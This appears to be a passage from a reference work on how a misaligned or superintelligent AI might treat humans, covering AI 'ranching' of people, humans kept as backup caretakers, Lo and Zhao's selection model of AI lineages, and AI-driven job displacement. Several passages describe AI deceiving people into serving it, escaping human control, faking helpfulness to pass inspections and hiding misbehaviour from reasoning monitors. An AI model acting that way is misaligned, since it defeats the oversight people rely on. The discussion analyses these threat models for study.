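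Grace also estimated what it would cost to hire ants. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, and she assumed that $5 would draw the ants away from foraging. She estimated from the time meat ants take to strip a carcass that such a colony could move about 70 g of material a day. She guessed that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 g of crumbs a day, so the ants could clean its floor for about $5, while light cleaning by people in the United States costs around $35 an hour.

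In her view, the trade doesn't happen because we cannot tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes earlier. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply. Humans might not understand most of what a superintelligence thought about, but a bargain such as "move over there and we won't kill you" needs few concepts.

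A species that can communicate with another can command it as well as trade with it. People train dogs to do useful work, but they own the dogs rather than hire them. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and still forced them to work. Grace's argument gives a good reason to think that a much weaker species could be useful to a stronger one, but only a weak reason to expect the stronger species to pay for the work.

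She accepts that humans might eventually become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Ants can do things people cannot, whereas an AI may one day do everything people do. But she sees no reason for this to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and thinks people might keep several niche uses for a while.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that humans are already doing what a scheming AI would want. He imagines an AI that uses people as servants but lets them believe it is serving them, so that they don't revolt. It would have them build power stations, chip factories and data centres, mine rare earths (which he thinks is too messy for robots), record their own conversations and hand over control of their weapons. Many people already work long hours at these tasks, and Stock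 adds that they are cheap.

This shows that people will work hard to build AI without anybody forcing them, but not that the AI will go on needing them. They do the work because other people pay them or because they want what AI can make possible, including robots that can replace human labour. Steering people in this way is also closer to herding than to ranching.

Stock rejects doomsday predictions, but he describes how an AI that had tired of its human servants might get rid of them. It would wait a century while people and machines together automated transport, factories, farming and housework, giving the AI everything it needed to manage without people. Then it would switch itself off without warning. Stock guesses that 95% of people would die within months because nobody would remember how to live without the technology. The machines could then restart and hunt down the survivors.

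Stock also claims that AI would prefer space, because it does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete for a wet planet. If he is right, the land people occupy has little value to an AI, so even a small yield from them might make them worth keeping. But as Soares argued, an AI with plenty of resources in space could still want those on Earth.

### Humans as a backup

funnyfranco (2025), in *Living with AGI*, an essay signed "A. Nobody", proposes a job for humans that might survive full automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any mental task as well as people, but the essay is about one that is already superintelligent. A solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics around the world, including the robots that would normally make repairs. Human bodies would keep working. An AI might therefore maintain some people as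 emergency caretakers, who could improvise repairs when its own systems had failed.

The caretakers would want to succeed because they would depend on the AI for food, comfort and safety. But this dependence is also a weakness, because a disaster that stopped the AI would cut off their supplies, and they would have to restart it before they ran out of food and water. The AI would therefore have to give them stores and tools that worked without it, which they could also use in a revolt.

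The essayist A. Nobody also doubts the scenario, because the AI could almost certainly design systems to do the same job. Humans would at best be an extra layer of protection, and even a negligible risk of rebellion might be enough for the AI to reject them. The essay concludes that humanity would probably not survive, and its author admits to "grasping at straws". A commenter suggests that sealed, duplicated machines would be a more robust backup because they would have no politics.

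An AI might also keep people in case they turn out to be useful later. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an online critique, examines the claim that recreating humanity would take more resources than preserving it. The critic notes that nobody has calculated this and finds the claim dubious, given how much nearly eight billion people consume today. The critic thinks the argument might at most justify keeping a small population with enough genetic variety to sustain itself.

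People might also be worth keeping for the information they produce. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay that draws on information theory, describes human behaviour as too unpredictable to simulate fully. A rough model of people would be enough for routine purposes, but a small invention or a cultural change could make it fail. But an AI that had removed people would have little need to predict them, since no human economy or culture would remain. Some AIs might want to study humans out of curiosity, or because humans could help them understand other species, but that would depend on what they wanted to learn.

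### The replacement objection

Several of these proposals share a problem. They require an AI capable enough to control humanity but not capable enough to find a better way of getting what humanity supplies. An evolutionary psychologist raised this problem in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an online discussion about whether oppression could last for thousands of generations. Another participant had pointed to factory farming, where one species already seems to hold others under total control.

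The psychologist replied, much as Soares did about cows, that people will stop raising animals for meat once they can grow meat without them. An AI that could exploit the labour of all humanity should likewise find something more efficient than humans. Machines advanced enough to keep people as batteries, as in the *Matrix* films, ought to be able to build fusion reactors instead. If so, AI would exploit humans for a time, and they would then go extinct.

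The objection is strong as a claim about the distant future. It would fail only if humans were the best possible source of something, and the only plausible candidate anyone has identified is goods that the AI wants because a human made them. An AI with that preference would be partly a keeper. Soares's point that an AI could build better trading partners out of the same atoms is also about what will eventually be possible.

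We can infer less from this about how long the stage might last. People have wanted cheaper meat for a long time, and they still keep cattle. An AI could know that a better method must exist and still lack the method, or the factories to carry it out. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) points out that AI systems currently run on electricity from a grid outside their control and are nowhere near self-sufficient. An AI that took power before becoming self-sufficient would have a reason to ranch people for the time being.

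Thompson notes that an AI that no longer needed anything from humans would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still poison or overheat their surroundings. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that greater damage would give them more incentive to find a way to pay. But an incentive would not give them the means, and it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that Thompson assumes needs nothing they make.

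### Numbers, freedom and breeding

A rancher keeps an extra animal only if it brings in more than its feed and land would earn in another use. Similarly, the number of humans a ranching AI kept would depend on what it wanted from them. If people were the best workers for a wide range of tasks, it might keep billions of them. If machines did better on nine plots of land out of ten, it would keep people only on the tenth.

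According to A. Nobody, an AI that kept humans as a backup would keep the smallest population that could do the job, because each additional person needs food, energy, space and medical care, and because small groups are easier to watch. A commenter thinks that several separate groups would be safer, since one uprising or accident could not destroy them all. To get down from eight billion people to a few such groups, the AI would have to kill almost everyone or hold births far below deaths for generations. If the ranch began with killing, the result for most people now living would be the same as removal.

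Thompson thinks an AI's self-interest would rule out pointless cruelty to the people it kept. He treats slavery as an extension of the case in which people cannot leave. The AI would own their output and pay them no market wage, but it would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised the total it could extract over time. It would also avoid torture to the extent that torture lowers output.

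The same reasoning does not protect people whose care takes more resources than they will ever produce. A dairy farmer has a financial reason to treat a sick cow that will recover and give milk, but none to keep feeding an old one that will never give milk again. A ranching AI would have no direct reason to look after people who were too old or too ill to work again. It might do so if their deaths upset the workers enough to reduce output, or if workers gave up part of their own share to support them.

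How much freedom people had would depend on the kind of work they did. An AI that wanted them to invest and invent might leave them property and predictable laws, since they would work less if they expected to lose everything. It could drive people harder at simple tasks that it could easily check. In either case, people would be dominated, because the AI could change the rules whenever it liked. They would also be unlikely to keep the right to leave, since that right limits how much a ruler can take.

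The caretakers' work would require initiative, so the writer A. Nobody expects the AI to control them mainly through comfort. Altering their genes or brains to make them obedient might damage the problem-solving ability for which it kept them. Instead, the AI would raise them in a secure world and teach them that life without it is chaos. After a few generations they would be unable to imagine an alternative, and they would police one another. A commenter replies that people so thoroughly conditioned might be of little use in an emergency. The AI would have to leave its caretakers enough independence to repair it in a disaster, and that independence might lead them to turn against it.

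Farmers decide which animals breed, when, and how often. A ranching AI would have a similar reason to control human births, because every child needs years of food and care before producing anything, and unplanned births would disrupt its plans for the size of the population. Control over births is the most likely cause of unrest, according to A. Nobody, who cites forced sterilization and China's one-child policy as measures that provoked lasting resentment. The AI might suppress the wish for children with drugs, use artificial wombs, or grant permission to have a child by lottery or as a reward for good service. Each method has risks. Drugs might dull the mind, and people who were refused a child might envy those who had one.

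A participant in the discussion of permanent totalitarianism described a stricter system, in which a government puts sterilizing chemicals into the environment and gives selected citizens a treatment that reverses the effect. A ruler with that power could also choose parents for their docility, as breeders do with livestock. The psychologist asked why a ruler would maintain a docile subspecies when it could automate the work.

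The psychologist also doubted that such control could last. Predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, keep adapting to each other, and people under an oppressive AI would likewise face strong selection for traits that helped them evade it. If the AI's goals and methods stayed fixed, people would eventually find a weakness. Someone replied that AI might change far too quickly for this to matter, since human evolution takes many generations and an AI could update itself at any time. An AI that controlled breeding could also stop traits that helped people evade it from spreading. The psychologist accepted that an AI free to revise its own values and priorities might stay ahead of the people it exploited, but such an AI might also come to want something humans do not produce.

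## Mutual dependence and how it could end

In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler thought that machines might be kind to people because machines would depend on people as much as people depend on "the lower animals". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao (2026), two finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes Butler's sentence about this dependence, then uses a mathematical model to examine when he would be right.

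Butler's comparison is less reassuring than he seems to have thought, because depending on animals did not make people treat them well. People in 1863 kept horses and pigs alive because they needed them, but they worked the horses hard and ate the pigs.

Biologists call a relationship between two populations *mutualism* if each benefits from the other. They usually measure benefit by survival and reproduction, which is a low standard. There are far more chickens than there would be if nobody ate them, but many of them live badly.

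### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One argument for optimism draws on how species and human groups already live together. Agents that could hurt each other and want different things rarely wipe out or subjugate each other. Far more often they cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. If AI follows the same pattern, even a powerful misaligned AI will probably leave humanity alone or work with it.

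Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the young. Zoologists think the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. People protect bees because they need them to pollinate crops. Most people never think about plankton. People could come close to wiping out jellyfish if they made it a priority, but a diver who meets one just swims away. Rival gangs tend to divide up territory because an opponent with nothing left to lose can do a lot of damage.

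Few of these cases involve a gap like the one between a superintelligence and humanity. The wolves and monkeys are fairly evenly matched, as are many rival gangs, so we can learn little from their restraint about an AI that people could not hurt. The gap between people and bees is much larger, but bees are safe only while nobody has a better way to pollinate crops. Beekeepers also house their bees, move them between orchards and take their honey, which is closer to ranching than to a bargain between equals.

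Jellyfish live where few people want to build, and they will never invent anything that threatens us. Soares argued that humans are neither out of the way nor harmless. Being ignored doesn't protect plankton either, because people still warm and acidify the water it lives in. The optimistic argument includes the concession that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, and that an AI could ruin us in the same incidental way.

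Counting relationships between species also makes peaceful outcomes look too likely, because most pairs of species never compete for anything. An AI that wanted the same land and power stations as people would be more like the first humans to reach a new continent. Many large animal species in the Americas and Australia died out after people arrived, although researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed.

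According to the optimistic argument, greater capability would make it easier for an AI to remove people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so capability alone doesn't make removal more likely. But in the examples above, the stronger side usually holds back because the weaker side is useful or can retaliate. As an AI became more capable, people would become less useful to it and less able to retaliate.

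Many people would also reject some of the outcomes that count as good in this argument. For example, an AI might in effect farm people, whose situation is compared to that of Bengal cats, which no longer have to find their own food. People kept this way would still be disempowered, even if they were well fed.

### Helping people as insurance

The animal examples do not explain when dependence leads to good treatment. Lo and Zhao try to explain this with natural selection. The AIs in their model don't plan ahead, unlike Thompson's patient ruler, and they don't have to want to reproduce. Some AIs get more attention and earn more money than others, and that money funds more copies and successors.

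The individual in the model is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao assume each cycle takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

An *aligned* instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health work. A *self-directed* instance uses all its resources to make more instances. These labels describe behaviour, whereas "misaligned" elsewhere in this reference describes an AI's goals. An AI with bad goals could behave in an aligned way for as long as doing so served its goals.

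Helping people may put an AI lineage at a disadvantage. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents may survive better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, and that competition between companies and between armies will favour such agents. If helpful AIs made people more prosperous, people might build more data centres, but selfish lineages could use these too. The helpful lineage would do all the work of helping and share the benefit with its rivals.

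Lo and Zhao's answer is that a single fault or coordinated shutdown can disable all AI instances of the same lineage, because they share software, hardware and power supplies. The number of instances can be large. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After such a failure, people decide what to repair and restart. If they give priority to instances that have helped them, then helping people works like insurance. It uses resources in ordinary times but improves the lineage's chance of being restored when it is in most danger.

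### A worked example

A lineage grows by multiplication, so one near wipeout can undo many good generations. The model therefore ranks lineages by the expected logarithm of their average reproduction:

G(f) = p log[f·aₛ + (1 − f)·bₛ] + (1 − p) log[f·aₙ + (1 − f)·bₙ].

Here f is the share of instances that behave in an aligned way, and p is the chance of a shock in any generation. The number of successors is a for an aligned instance and b for a self-directed one. The letter s marks a generation with a shock, and n marks a normal one. Over many generations, the lineage with the highest G outgrows the others.

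Suppose that shocks come in 10% of generations. A self-directed instance leaves 2 successors in a normal generation but only 0.1 in a shock. An aligned instance leaves 1.6 in a normal generation and 1.0 in a shock. The table compares three lineages over ten generations that include one shock.

| Lineage | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Growth over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
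| All self-directed | × 2.00 | × 0.10 | × 51 |
| 40% aligned | × 1.84 | × 0.46 | × 111 |
| All aligned | × 1.60 | × 1.00 | × 69 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest simple average, 1.81 successors per generation against 1.54 for the aligned one, but it grows the least. The mixed lineage grows the most because it gives up little growth in normal times and keeps nearly half its instances in a shock.

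A share of 40% is the best possible in this example. If c is the fraction of its normal reproduction that an aligned instance gives up, here 0.2, then the best share is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × bₛ/(aₛ − bₛ) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The 0.5 reflects how often the insurance is useful compared with what instances give up for it. The 0.1 is a deduction because self-directed instances can also recover without being helpful. People might restart some of them by mistake, or the lineage might repair itself. Either would reduce the advantage of being helpful.

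Selection would favour no alignment at all if self-directed instances could recover unaided to more than about 0.36 in a shock while aligned ones stayed at 1.0. Lo and Zhao instead assume that self-repair benefits both kinds equally, so the gap between them stays at 0.9 and alignment disappears once the self-directed instances reach 0.5.

The example also assumes that instances act independently, so a lineage can contain both kinds of behaviour. If all instances always did the same thing, selection would favour either full alignment or none. With the original numbers, full alignment would win (69 against 51), but it would lose if self-repair raised the figure for self-directed instances from 0.1 to just 0.14. The independence assumption can fail because agents can coordinate, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

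### How the advantage disappears

The insurance works only if people direct their help accurately and AI can't manage without it. Lo and Zhao derive a threshold for each condition. Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment reduces an instance's normal reproduction by 10%. Even with perfect targeting and no self-repair, selection then favours at most 20% alignment. For selection to favour any alignment, by their formula, people would have to restart aligned instances about 86% of the time and self-directed ones no more than 14% of the time. Once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

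People could avoid this problem by rewarding helpful AI in normal times as well, for example with extra hardware or data. If aligned instances then reproduced at least as fast as self-directed ones in every generation, selection would favour full alignment even if shocks were rare. This would work only if people controlled resources that AI still needed and could tell aligned behaviour from self-directed behaviour.

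Lineages can also evolve self-repair. In the worked example, aligned instances give up a fifth of their normal reproduction and gain 0.9 successors in a shock. If putting the same fifth into backup systems gained them more than 0.9 successors, selection would favour self-repair instead. In the model, alignment falls to zero as soon as self-repair yields more successors.

Alignment can fade even without better technology, because a growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Suppose that the 0.1 in the example comes from self-repair and that people restart only aligned instances. If the AI population doubles, each aligned instance gets half as much help, and the best aligned share falls from 40% to 30%. If the population grows fivefold, the share falls to zero. Whether this happens depends on the kind of help, since engineers can replace only so many burnt-out machines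 at a time, but a software patch can repair any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume shared help in this part of the paper and patch-like help in another.

People may also stop directing their help accurately. Checking how an AI behaves takes time and money, but everybody may benefit from the better behaviour that results. In the model, people inherit a tendency to check or not. If the benefits reach everyone equally, those who don't check have more descendants, and checking dies out. If the checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, the habit can spread, but usually only if enough people already have it. Below that number, there is too little checking to make AI behave better, so there is no benefit to keep.

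This part of the model describes people least well. Human selection takes many generations, and a government could tax everyone to pay for AI inspectors, as governments do for food inspectors. But the same free-rider problem could arise much faster between companies or countries if each hoped somebody else would do the checking.

### Alignment too weak for human survival

Even if selection favours some alignment, people may need more. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

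human growth = g + E × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm],

where g is the rate without AI and E is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. Suppose that exposure can rise without limit and that self-directed behaviour does as much harm as aligned behaviour does good. More than half of all AI behaviour must then be aligned to prevent human decline. A lineage with the 40% from the worked example would go on helping people while humanity died out. If there is a limit to exposure, people need less alignment, because their own growth makes up for part of the harm.

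The model also lets the size of the human population affect AI behaviour. More people can restart more machines, so AI has more reason to help them, and that help makes the human population grow. The same process can run in reverse. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, alignment rose high enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Outcomes differed because the shocks came at different times. In one run that went well for people, five shocks in the first human generation held back AI numbers while the human population grew. A run that went badly had only one shock in that generation.

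Butler's conjecture is strongest when AI cannot repair itself at all. If AI then harms people, fewer remain to restart it, and the next shock cuts its numbers sharply. People then recover, and AI can grow again. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI can't drive the human population towards zero. But populations in their model can recover however small they become, whereas a few hundred real survivors might not. Complete dependence therefore makes extinction less likely but doesn't prevent a terrible decline.

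### When human control ends

People currently decide which AI systems to fund and run, so they can favour alignment by holding back systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a policy. The self-directed type ignores the rules, and the compliant type helps people. The display type behaves selfishly but spends resources to look helpful, while the escape type spends resources to reproduce where people have no control.

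The table gives one of their examples. Compliance reduces an AI's reproduction by 10% of its normal rate, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. The penalty is the share of its reproduction that an instance loses if inspectors judge it self-directed. The figures show how fast each type reproduces compared with an unpenalized self-directed AI.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Which type wins |
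|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish behaviour still does better. Above it, compliant AIs lose too much when inspectors wrongly punish them, and AIs do better by putting effort into looking good. If looking good took no more effort than complying, no penalty would favour real help. Lo and Zhao cite a similar experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which strong penalties for misbehaviour that showed in a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its misbehaviour.

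Suppose that control works and most AI is aligned when control ends. Selection then depends only on what people still do for AI. Suppose also that people help all instances equally, that full alignment reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, and that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. In that time, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its initial value.

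The decline is much slower if people keep favouring aligned instances to some extent. In simulations of this kind, the average aligned share was still at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended. It was falling towards a level between 20% and 48%, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. People would have centuries to correct the problem, but they would see little sign of it at first.

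Keeping control also depends on people still being able to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao show that this ability may shrink as AI becomes more reliable, and they compare this decline to gradual disempowerment.

### How much weight the model can bear

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how often whole AI lineages fail, how accurately people direct their help, or how AI affects human population growth. To see how much these numbers matter, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from illustrative ranges, assuming that AI could not repair itself. In 2.4% of the combinations, selection favoured enough alignment for humans to survive.

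That figure depends heavily on the ranges. Making one of four assumptions more favourable raised it to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7%. Rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal reproduction raised it to 36.4%. But if AI could restore itself just a tenth as well as people could, selection favoured no alignment at all in 95% of the combinations. These are percentages of combinations and don't measure how likely each one is. Still, the self-repair result shows that a small degree of independence may be enough to remove the incentive to help.

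The equation for human growth assumes that AI makes the population grow or shrink, but it doesn't specify how. Population growth is a poor measure of how well people live. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, so an AI that made everyone prosperous might appear harmful in the model, while one that bred people like livestock might appear helpful.

The AIs in the model also have no foresight. A superintelligence could help people until it was able to repair itself and then stop, which is the danger Bostrom warned of. Lo and Zhao accept that more capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that judge them. The display type in their model captures some of the consequences of this behavior, but not the planning behind it.

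### Breeding, escape and merger

Biologists have reached similar conclusions about control without relying on this model. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in April 2026, considers AI systems that could evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Such AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The technology magazine *Stuff* compares this to bacteria picking up genes from one another, because an AI could work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find and copy code that provided them.

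The researchers want people to keep absolute, centralized control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. Eörs Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might otherwise replace or at least dominate humans. Lo and Zhao's results suggest that such control might not be enough, because breeders can only select for traits they can see. Dog breeders can check a puppy's coat, but people inspecting AIs might just be selecting the ones that are good at passing inspections.

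Other researchers doubt that the danger is close. The blogger prior probability notes in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* that Maarten Boudry replied to the paper in July with *Domesticated, not feral*, which described evolvable AI as not yet a Darwinian threat. Both sides could be right if AI is under human control today but could escape it later.

Lo and Zhao also mention a model by Chakraborty (2026), which treats humans and AI as two populations in a mutualism and examines whether the relationship is stable. Both models keep the partners separate, but humans and AI might instead combine so closely that neither could reproduce without the other. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this could happen if children inherited their parents' AI, which would only require copying its algorithms onto the child's device. Families with a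 helpful AI might then have more surviving children, which would spread copies of that AI.

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since suggested that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells, and calls the idea speculative. If parents passed AI on to their children, the partners' interests would align more firmly than under Lo and Zhao's insurance, because an AI that harmed its family would reduce its own chance of being copied. But this works only if AI spreads mainly in this way. Companies currently copy the same model to millions of unrelated users, so a model can spread widely whether or not any particular family does well.

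A merger might not preserve human independence either. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, were once independent microbes, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that humans and AI might form one evolutionary individual without forming one mind, so people could become parts of something larger and still have interests of their own.

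*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) looks for a reason a much stronger AI would keep up a partnership with humans. Hendrycks compares this partnership to coral, which houses algae and gets energy from them. He proposes that an AI should care about others in proportion to how much of its own identity they carry, including memories and shared projects. If an AI had spent years working with one person and nobody else shared that history, losing the person would mean losing part of itself. For this to work, AI companies would have to build personal, private AIs instead of one model that serves everyone.

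An AI could undermine this bond by copying itself. In the simplest version of Hendrycks's formula, everyone who carries a memory gets an equal share of the credit for it. A person who shares a memory with one AI gets half the credit, but that falls to a thousandth if the AI makes 998 copies of itself. The AI would still have some reason to care about the person, but most of what it valued would be in its own copies.

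Hendrycks also expects AIs to watch how others treat weaker partners. An AI that discarded people once it no longer needed them might do the same to an outdated AI, and every AI will be outdated one day. This concern could protect people if AIs regard them as former partners. But people rarely refuse to do business with a farmer because he sends old cows to slaughter, and AIs might see a similar difference between themselves and us. Coral is not a very secure model either, because corals expel their algae when the sea gets too warm, and many of the corals then starve.

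## Losing income and influence without a takeover

People could lose income and influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose customers. Governments automate for similar reasons. Each decision makes people a little less necessary, though nobody involved may want people in general to become poor or powerless.

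The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Displacement is closer to the accumulative kind, though it need not end in a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes displacement as unintentional and describes one path in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work, and people can no longer afford basic necessities. In the best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people would lose political and cultural influence along with their income. The outcome depends largely on whether people could still earn money by working.

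### Trade does not guarantee a living wage

The main argument for optimism about wages relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle Thompson used to explain why an AI might leave zinc to humans. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other valuable work to do it than somebody else would. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

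In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith illustrates this with a doctor. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Suppose she would produce only $50 as an engineer.

| Who does what for an hour | Engineering | Medicine | Total |
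|---|---|---|---|
| The AI treats patients and the human does engineering | $50 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| The AI does engineering and the human treats patients | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but every hour it spends with patients means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering work. It makes more sense for the human to treat the patients.

The most she can charge depends on the price of computing power. The AI needs 12 minutes to do as much medicine as she does in an hour. While its time is worth $2,000 an hour, those 12 minutes cost $400, so she can charge the full $200 that her work is worth. If computing power becomes so plentiful that the AI rents for $1 an hour, 12 minutes cost 20 cents, and no patient will pay her more than that for an hour's work. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and hiring her still saves a little computing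 power. But she earns only $2 for a ten-hour day, which isn't enough to live on if food costs $10 a day.

Under comparative advantage, people and AI can both gain from trade at some price, but that price may be too low for people to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that we can't tell from the principle how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

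### Does computing power have to stay scarce?

Smith argues only that well-paid human work is possible, not certain. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that this depends on something limiting the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or laws that restrict how much land and energy data centres may use. Econlib, an economics website, is likewise optimistic because people are short of time, whereas AI is short of computing power.

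Many of Smith's readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. The value of AI's best use would therefore keep rising, and so would the cost of using AI for anything else. But each further use of AI tends to be worth less than the one before. The billionth AI that trades shares will not earn as much as the first, and at some point running another AI doctor becomes more profitable.

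Pascual Restrepo examines this with a formal model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as may be true of energy production and national security. All other work, which may include hospitality and the arts, is *supplementary*.

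It might seem that AI and people should divide the bottlenecks between them. Restrepo explains why this wouldn't last. The AI's part would expand every year while the human part stayed the same size and held everything else back. AI therefore ends up doing some of every bottleneck task, even where people do it too. The cost of computing then sets a ceiling on pay:

wage ≤ price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work.

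In the basic model, the price of computing power settles at a constant level above zero. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising, while the economy continues to grow. This contradicts Smith's claim that the cost of diverting AI to lesser tasks rises without limit. A second version, in which AI also does scientific research, supports his claim better. Better technology makes each unit of computing power more productive, so by the same formula wages rise too, though more slowly than the economy.

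In both versions, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total, even at the higher estimate. Workers could earn more than they do today and still receive almost none of the world's income.

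Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so employers would have to pay them at least as much as they could make there. But this holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, which they might not be able to afford if they had to bid against AI companies. Restrepo notes that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That would help people who own land, but tenants could end up worse off.

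Smith also considers competition for energy the main danger. AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He points out that cash-crop farming is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith expects governments to step in before AI causes anything similar. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply by one of his subscribers, objects that this is a different argument, because it relies on politics rather than economics to keep people alive.

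The subscriber also points out that most jobs use valuable equipment or materials, which an AI might use better. Suppose an AI driver costs $2 an hour, while a human driver adds $3 an hour in accident costs. The human would cost a delivery firm more than the AI even if he worked for nothing. It might also take longer to explain a task to a person than to have an AI do it. One reader answered that AIs would be too busy with work such as fusion research to drive vans. That is true only if there is too little computing power for both, which is Smith's condition.

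### What happened to the horses

Horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not protect them from motor vehicles. The number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890, and by about 90% in Europe, according to Our World in Data. Feed became cheaper over this period, according to Smith, but city stables and the time people spent looking after horses became too expensive because both had more profitable uses.

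The comparison with horses suggests that a worker's labour can become worth less than it costs to keep that worker alive. It doesn't imply that people would disappear the way horses did, because owners stopped breeding horses they didn't need, and nobody makes that decision for human workers.

In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. The first is that horses and engines were nearly *perfect substitutes*, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses in every task. An AI, by contrast, might replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People could then specialize in the work where AI's lead is smallest. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without a university education are far from perfect substitutes.

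However, the ceiling on wages in Restrepo's model doesn't require perfect substitution, because AI's advantage over people can vary by task. Engines may not have been equally good at every task either. Motor vehicles took over city streets well before tractors took over most farm work, but that lag only delayed the fall in horse numbers.

Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology and horses can't. Food is much cheaper than it used to be, but farmers can still earn a living because a tractor lets them produce far more. This worked because the tractor needed a driver. If AI can drive it better at lower cost, a better tractor won't raise the farmer's wage, though it may still help a farmer who owns the land.

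The third reason is that people own the AIs and will spend much of the income on things other people make. When computers made office work faster, customers spent most of the savings on restaurants and health care, where people still do much of the work, rather than on more computing. Many people will also pay extra for something made by hand. Horses were in a different position because they didn't own the engines that replaced them. But workers with no capital would still depend on what the owners of AI want to buy. Tabarrok accepts that the argument could fail if people spent most of their lives in virtual worlds and competed for status goods that only AI could make. He also worries about robots that are cheap enough to replace workers but don't make the economy much richer.

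### What employment figures can tell us

Past wages give some grounds for optimism. Smith notes that the typical American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, although machines had taken over many jobs in between. Kulveit and colleagues write that workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

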